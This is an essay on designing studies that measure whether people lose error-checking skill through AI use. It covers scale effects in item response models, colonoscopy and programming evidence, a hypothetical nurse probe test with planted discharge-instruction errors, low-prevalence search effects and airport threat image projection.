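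An easy question can reveal a large loss. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without. Afterwards, 25 of the 26 who had worked without AI could recall at least part of a line of their own code, so the question was easy for them. Seven of the 29 who had used AI could recall nothing. That gap is far larger than half a unit of skill, though remembering code is a different ability from finding errors in it, and the study included no statistical tests on single questions.

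The Polish colonoscopy study is a more disputed example of an outcome that didn't change. Two related outcomes did not fall significantly, and Margondai and colleagues treat this as evidence against a real loss of skill. The full results reported by Budzyń and colleagues make that objection much weaker.

The first outcome, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same as the 21% fall in the adenoma detection rate. The 20% fall was not significant (p = 0.071) because the number of adenomas varies a lot from patient to patient.

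The second outcome, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are large or have a more worrying structure. If this number had also fallen by 21%, the drop would have been 0.013. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.03, so the study was not precise enough to distinguish such a drop from no change.

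Advanced adenomas may also be easier to see, in which case even a real loss of skill would barely affect how many doctors find. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers more than 17,000 colonoscopies, AI mainly helped doctors find very small growths. They found advanced adenomas in 5.6% of procedures with AI and 5.7% without, which suggests that they were missing few that AI could have shown them. However, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 22 studies in which AI slightly raised the detection rate for advanced growths, from 11.5% to 12.7%, so doctors working alone do seem to miss some.

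Cancers are probably the closest thing to a blatant probe here. The Polish doctors found six cancers before AI and eight after, but these counts are too small to show whether their skill changed, or by how much.

### Losses that easy probes cannot reveal

In the examples so far, people become worse at catching every kind of error. When the loss is uniform like this, researchers can make up for easy probes by collecting more responses. This doesn't work if the loss is selective, so that people lose some kinds of checking and keep others.

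The one-parameter model cannot represent the loss of one skill but not another, because it gives each person only one θ. Suppose people have one skill for checking form, such as noticing a garbled phrase, and another for checking meaning, such as noticing that a figure is wrong. If only the second declines, detection of garbled phrases stays at 98.2%, and increasing the number of responses to them from 2,800 to 2.8 million would not reveal the loss.

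A selective loss is plausible for AI users, though it is unknown whether one occurs. They read AI output every day, which keeps them in practice at noticing odd wording, but they may seldom have to recall a fact or work out what a program should do, because the AI does that for them.

The model can at least show what such a loss would look like. The made-up readers who caught 95% of blatant errors both before and after a year of AI use caught 40% of plausible errors before that year and 20% after it. If they had only one skill, that drop would mean a loss of about one unit, and they would have caught only 88% of the blatant errors afterwards. They still caught 95%, so the one-skill model doesn't fit them.

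*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied students who built a game with and without coding agents, and its questions could help separate the two kinds of skill. Students had to recall names and snippets from their code, and separately explain what a snippet was for and what would happen to the game if the code changed. A similar division would suit a test with planted errors, but researchers would still have to make sure that a larger drop on one kind of question was not due to that kind being harder.

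### A larger drop does not prove a selective loss

In the first table, skill fell by half a unit for every probe, but detection fell by 12.4 points on the middling probe and only 1.1 on the blatant one. This difference comes entirely from the scale. If the blatant probe was a garbled phrase and the middling one a wrong figure, a researcher might wrongly conclude that people had kept their ability to check form and lost their ability to check meaning.

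In relative terms, the loss instead seems worst on the hardest errors. Detection fell by 39% of its starting value for the very hard probe, 22% for the middling probe and 1% for the blatant one. The odds of detection, meaning the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss, fell by 39% for every probe.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in memory research. In its example, the share of correct answers drops between 5 and 20 seconds after learning, and it drops more in one of two conditions. Whether people also forget faster in that condition depends on how the share of correct answers relates to the quality of the memory, which is what researchers want to know about. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. With two of the curves, people forgot faster in that condition, with a third they forgot equally fast, and with the fourth they forgot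 more slowly.

The same reversal can happen with errors. Suppose detection of form errors falls from 90% to 80%, and detection of meaning errors from 60% to 45%. The drop is larger for meaning errors, at 15 points compared with 10. Under the one-parameter model, however, the skill of checking form has fallen by 0.8 units and the skill of checking meaning by only 0.6.

Among the programming students, for example, the number of AI users who couldn't recall any of their code rose from 7 to 12 of 29 in the two days after the session, while the number in the other group stayed at 1 of 26. This is weak evidence that the AI users forgot faster, because if the odds of failure had risen just as much in the other group, the expected number there would have been about two people instead of one. The study's overall quiz scores showed no difference in the rate of forgetting.

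Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller in some clinics because their adenoma detection rates were low at the start and had less room to fall. This can explain only part of the difference. In the clinic with the highest starting rate, detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. The same change in odds would have taken the clinic with the lowest rate from 21.7% to about 14%, but its rate fell only to 20.9%. The rest could be chance, or it could be regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues also mention. A clinic that happens to have an unusually high rate in one period will tend to have a lower one in the next.

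### How to establish a selective loss

Loftus argues that some patterns don't depend on the scale. If detection of one kind of error falls while detection of the other rises, no choice of scale can turn this into an equal loss. The same is true if detection of one kind falls and detection of the other stays exactly the same, provided that neither is at 0% or 100%. A drop from 98% to 97% doesn't count as staying the same, since it may look like no change and still reflect a real loss. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) offers a statistical test for patterns that no change of scale could remove.

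The simplest solution is to match the difficulty of the probes. If people initially catch 60% of both form errors and meaning errors, an equal loss of skill should lower both rates equally, so a clear difference between the later rates can't be due to the scale.

The Guangzhou radiology study happens to include a comparison like this. Senior radiologists caught spelling errors about as often as they caught a mixed group of wrong dates, numbers and units, whereas residents did much worse on the mixed group. Because the seniors found both kinds about equally hard, the residents' larger shortfall on the mixed group probably isn't an effect of scale, which suggests that the two kinds of error require partly different skills. But the study compared different people rather than following the same people over time, and it included few errors of each kind.

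Two probes matched on average difficulty can still depend on skill to different degrees. Catching one may be mostly luck, while only skilled people catch the other. A general loss of skill would then lower detection of the second probe more. Researchers can check for this in the first test, before any loss has occurred, by comparing how strongly each probe separates people who do well overall from people who do badly.

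The alternative is to fit a model that lets the loss of skill differ from probe to probe. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) uses such a model to study whether antidepressants affect some symptoms more than others. The model estimates the average effect, how much the effect varies across symptoms, and whether the effect is related to how common the symptom is. In a skill test, planted errors would replace the symptoms and AI use would replace the drug. The model could then estimate whether the loss is greater on harder errors.

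Ignoring such variation can also create a false impression that a treatment works differently for people who started at different levels, according to the antidepressant study. For example, researchers might wrongly conclude that AI use harms beginners more than experts, when in fact it makes everyone worse at catching a certain kind of error.

Fitted models have their own assumptions. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated an experiment with a true average effect of 2 and analysed the results with an item response model that assumes the same effect for everyone. The model's estimate was correct when that assumption held, but substantially wrong when the effect varied from person to person. Losses from AI use almost certainly vary in this way, so researchers should not assume that using such a model removes the scale problem.

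### What skill-loss studies report about difficulty

Nobody seems to have published a skill-loss study that reports how many planted errors people caught at several levels of difficulty. Liu and colleagues could have done something similar for problem solving, because their fraction problems required one, two or three steps. But they report the average loss across the three final problems, which doesn't show whether the loss was greater on harder problems.

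Their result also mixes skill with effort. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and in the first experiment those who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. If they had skipped only 11% and solved the additional problems as often as the ones they attempted, the gap in solved problems would have fallen from 17 points to about 11. The same adjustment in the replication reduces the gap from 6 points to about 4. People probably skip hard problems more often than easy ones, so a larger drop on hard problems could reflect less patience instead of less skill.

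Studies that measure something other than accuracy avoid the ceiling but still have the other difficulties. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured how many logic puzzles people solved per minute, which can reveal a difference even when nearly every answer is right. In the last phase, without AI, people who had earlier asked it for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because slower solvers were more likely to want help.

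Comparing studies by effect size doesn't remove the influence of difficulty either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) contrasts the losses found by Liu and colleagues with an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. But the size of an effect in standard deviations depends on the difficulty of the test. In the worked example, the same loss of half a unit amounts to 0.25 standard deviations on the middling probe and 0.07 on the blatant one, so two studies could report very different effects even if their participants had lost the same amount of skill.

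## How can a study build a defensible set of probes?

A set of probes is defensible if the researchers decided why to include each error before they tested anyone, and if other people can check those reasons. It is best to start with errors the AI system makes in actual use. The researchers then need to pair each error with a correct version for comparison, have experts confirm the error, and try it out in a trial run. Nobody seems to have published a skill-loss study that did all of this.

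In a made-up example, a hospital is about to introduce an AI system that drafts discharge instructions, which tell patients going home about their medicines, wound care, warning signs and appointments. Nurses will check each draft against the patient's record. Researchers want to know whether nurses get worse at finding errors after six months of checking AI drafts. They test 60 nurses before and after, along with 60 nurses on wards that will get the system later. Without the second group, they couldn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having taken the test before.

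### Naming the skill and collecting errors

Because "checking AI output" is too vague to test, the researchers define the skill as finding anything wrong or missing in a draft that could mislead the patient and writing what the draft should say, with the record open and no AI help. An error counts as caught only if the nurse corrects it, because the doctors who edited faulty patient messages often left the error in place. At both tests, the researchers tell the nurses that some drafts contain errors. The instruction has to be the same each time because one like it had a very large effect on code reviewers.

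To collect natural errors, the researchers run the hospital's version of the system on 1,200 past records. A nurse and a pharmacist each compare every draft with its record. They will still miss some errors, so the researchers also plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

Suppose the reviewers find 120 errors, each in a different draft. Two people independently sort the errors by features such as how close they are to the truth, what exposes them, and whether something is missing. In one draft, a patient is told to take rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots, twice a day, but the dose in the record is once a day. The error is plausible because patients take apixaban, a similar drug, twice a day. A nurse can catch it by checking the medicines list in the record, or from memory.

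### Frequent errors or dangerous ones?

Clinicians also rate which errors could seriously harm a patient if nobody caught them.

| Kind of error | Found in 1,200 drafts | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine instructions | 18 | 12 |
| Missing warning or instruction | 48 | 14 |
| Advice that doesn't fit the patient | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong appointment details | 24 | 1 |
| All | 120 | 30 |

If each nurse gets 20 probes, three will concern medicines if the probes match the proportions of all natural errors, and eight will if they match the proportions of the serious ones. Choosing by frequency suits a study of how many errors get past nurses, and choosing by severity suits a study of how much harm those errors could do. Either choice is reasonable, but the researchers have to state it before they see any results.

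They can also give each nurse five errors of each kind, then weight the results using weights fixed in advance. This is probably the better plan here because it yields 300 responses per kind from 60 nurses, whereas a set chosen by frequency would yield only 180 for medicines.

### Turning errors into probes

Each faulty draft needs a correct version that differs only in the error. Half of the nurses read the faulty version and half the correct one, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate come from the same texts. To correct the rivaroxaban draft, the researchers change "twice a day" to "once a day", but they must also change a later line about taking a tablet "with breakfast and with supper". When the error is an omission, the correct version is a sentence longer, so the researchers vary the length of the other drafts to keep nurses from spotting the faulty ones by length.

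The two tests together need 80 pairs, 20 of each kind, but the reviewers found only 18 medicine errors. To fill the gap, the researchers can copy the pattern of a natural error into another patient's draft. They should label these errors as planted and compare how often nurses catch planted and natural errors, because one kind can be harder to catch than the other.

Three clinicians who had no part in the writing then check each error. The researchers show them the passage and the record and ask whether the passage is wrong. If the clinicians had to find the errors unaided, the set would lose the ones that are hardest to notice. The clinicians also search the correct versions for accidental errors, because a nurse who correctly flagged one would be scored as raising a false alarm. The researchers drop any pair that the clinicians disagree about.

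The researchers next run a pilot test with 40 nurses from another hospital. If there are 100 candidate pairs and each nurse reads 50 drafts, half of them faulty, about ten nurses see each error. If five of the ten catch it, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The researchers can therefore identify errors that nearly everyone or nearly no one catches, but they can't rank the rest by difficulty. They remove most of the very easy and very hard errors because, under the item response model, probes of medium difficulty require the fewest responses to detect a loss. They also report what they removed, since results on the remaining errors can't be used to estimate what share of all natural errors nurses would catch.

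### Two tests, six months apart

Nurses may remember a draft they have seen before, so each test needs its own set. The researchers divide the 80 pairs into sets A and B, matched by kind, features and rough difficulty. Half of the nurses take A first and B six months later, and the other half take B first. If B is six points harder, the nurses who took A first will seem to have lost six points and the others to have gained six, so the average change across all the nurses will still be right.

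Both sets should come from the same version of the AI system, even if the hospital has updated it in the meantime. The nurses don't see the answers until after the second test, because feedback would train them.

Suppose the nurses have lost some ability to check medicine instructions and nothing else. The results might look like this:

| | Caught before | Caught after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
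| Wrong medicine instructions | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Missing warning or instruction | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Advice that doesn't fit the patient | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Wrong appointment details | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Overall, kinds weighted equally | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| Overall, weighted by frequency | 63.5% | 60.5% | 3 |
| Overall, weighted by share of serious errors | 60.7% | 52.7% | 8 |

The overall loss is three, five or eight points depending on the weights, and a reader can't tell from any of these figures that nurses now miss twice as many medicine errors. The study should therefore report each kind of error separately, with its false-alarm rate and d′. It should also publish the probes once nobody needs them for another test.

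### How one probe affects the next

A nurse who reads a draft saying that a male patient should attend a pregnancy check may distrust every draft that follows. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found this kind of effect in two experiments where people searched for targets with an automated aid. When the aid made errors on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones. A blatant error in a probe test could likewise raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on later drafts.

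A recent experiment with generative AI did not clearly find such an effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant.

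This is weaker evidence against Madhavan and colleagues than it may seem. The adjusted difference in bids was about one cent, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 3 cents. Two additional errors lowered bids by two to three cents, so the experiment could have missed an extra effect of easy-task errors that was just as large. Easy-task errors did lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be significantly more than hard-task errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

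The experiments also measured different things. A bid shows whether someone wants to use a tool, while Madhavan and colleagues recorded whether people accepted its answers. Nurses who have to use the system can't bid less for it, but they can read its drafts more suspiciously. An AI system can make a subtle mistake in a simple diagram, so an error on an easy task isn't necessarily blatant. Neither experiment compared blatant and subtle errors on the same task.

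The position of the first error probably matters too. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an automated aid's failures had a stronger effect on trust and complacency than its correct recommendations did. A few correct drafts after a blatant error may therefore not restore a nurse's earlier trust.

Until there is better evidence, it seems safest to start every test with a few correct drafts and keep blatant errors for the end, where they can still show whether a nurse was paying attention but can't influence earlier answers. The drafts in between should appear in a different random order for each nurse, without long runs of faulty ones. No draft should contain more than one error, because a nurse who finds one may stop looking. Both tests should contain the same number of errors.

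Random order also lets the researchers compare how often nurses catch the same error early and late in a session. A higher rate late in the session would suggest that earlier errors had put them on guard. Tiredness lowers the late rate, so equal rates don't rule out either effect. Splitting the 40 drafts over several short sessions should reduce both problems.

### How many drafts should contain an error?

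In the example, one everyday draft in ten contains an error, but half of the drafts in the test do. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

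The same thing happens to specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in ordinary work but only 12% in the session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. Part of the gap may have other causes, since people probably read differently when they know they are in a study.

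A test in which half of the drafts are wrong will therefore probably overstate the share of errors that nurses catch on the ward, but it should distort d′ much less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before they reported one, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in the evidence people needed, so the average increase may be too high. The increase was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Nurses seldom get such feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in many laboratory experiments.

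Suppose nurses in the test catch 80% of the errors and wrongly mark 20% of the correct drafts, which gives a d′ of about 1.68. If they object less readily on the ward and wrongly mark only 5% of the correct drafts, the same d′ means they catch about 52% of the errors. The researchers could match the everyday proportion of errors instead, but 20 errors would then require 200 drafts. At three minutes each, the test would take ten hours instead of two.

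How often people miss a particular kind of target also seems to depend on how rare that kind is. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the example, medicine errors occur in 1.5% of everyday drafts and 12.5% of the test drafts, so the test may make nurses unusually alert to them.

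That alertness could carry over to the second test and hide a loss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters, and in some blocks added 50 trials that always contained a target. The extra trials made students better at finding only the letter that appeared in them. Students' eye movements showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often.

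Withholding feedback probably won't prevent this, because Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to targets seeming more common. Their tests took place within single sessions, so it is unknown whether the effect would last six months. Comparing the results with those of nurses on wards that don't use AI helps address this problem, because the first test should affect both groups equally.

### Threats planted in airport X-ray images

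Airports have planted artificial threats during live screening for more than 25 years. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American system with nearly 2,400 such images. If the screener missed one, the conveyor belt stopped and the screener saw a message that the threat was fictional, with an instruction to search the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes similar messages when screeners catch an inserted threat and when they raise an alarm but the system has inserted nothing.

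The images come from managed libraries. In *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the defence company QinetiQ says that in Britain it maintains the set of threat items and reviews new libraries for the authorities. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport where each library had about 1,000 images, with every item shown from four angles. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The system inserted a threat image into about 3% of bags, at a random position.

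An unusual viewing angle, overlap with other objects and a cluttered bag each make a threat harder to see in an X-ray image. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate such features. They also measured the difficulty of each threat image by how often screeners had missed it in a year of use.

Screeners who catch more artificial threats also tend to catch more real ones. Buser and colleagues compared TIP results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. A screener whose TIP detection rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the artificial ones, so TIP results overestimate how many real threats they would catch.

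One reason may be that some TIP images are too easy. The 51 screeners in the main study by Riz à Porta and colleagues considered 34% of the images unrealistic. The figure was 8% when the system placed the threat in a bag and 65% when it placed the threat among loose items in a tray. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Preparing the whole image in advance would let somebody check it first, as the clinicians do with the nurses' drafts.

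People may also come to recognise the probes. The average detection rate at the airport rose to more than 90% over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. In a skill-loss study, a rise caused by recognition could hide a real decline in skill. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%. The system also provided no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

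The high detection rates made it harder to tell screeners apart. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 189. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its new reliability is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

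If the nurses' probes worked as well as the airport's did in the first six months, a test with 20 probes would have a reliability of only about 0.33, meaning that about two thirds of the variation in nurses' scores would be due to chance. The test could still compare groups, but it would be a poor basis for judging any one nurse.

### Cost, deception and danger

Building the set in the example takes about 330 hours: 200 to review the drafts at five minutes each, 30 to confirm the errors and 100 for the pilot. The tests take another 480 hours of nurses' time, as would any test of this length. A set built in less time can waste those 480 hours if most of its errors turn out to be too easy to catch. Hospitals that use the same system could share a set, as long as they kept it secret from the nurses.

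The researchers can avoid most deception by telling the nurses that the drafts come from past records and that some contain errors, some of them planted, without revealing which drafts are faulty. Airport screeners also know that TIP monitors them, but they can face consequences for their scores, since the European Union requires extra training for those below a threshold. The nurses' managers should not see individual scores, especially because chance accounts for so much of them.

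Planting errors in live work would show more directly what nurses catch on an ordinary day, but its use in airports doesn't mean it would be safe in a hospital. A TIP threat exists only on the screen, and after catching it, the screener examines the same bag again without it. An error in a real patient's discharge instructions could harm the patient. Software could restore the correct text when the nurse approves the draft, but by then the nurse may have told the patient to take rivaroxaban twice a day.

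Evans and colleagues added whole cases to the workload instead of altering current patients' images. This suits radiologists, who often don't meet the patients whose images they read. But ward nurses would quickly notice instructions for a patient who isn't there, and each extra draft would take time away from real patients.

Planted errors might also improve checking, as the extra trials did for Becker and colleagues' students, who raised no more false alarms. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, which inserted bursts of frequent targets, increased both detection and false alarms. This possible benefit doesn't justify putting dangerous errors into real instructions when a test with past records can measure the same skill.

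Researchers can have a duty to act on what they find even when a test uses past records. If nearly all nurses miss a serious kind of error in the first test, the researchers should tell the hospital immediately, even though the training that follows would spoil the comparison six months later.
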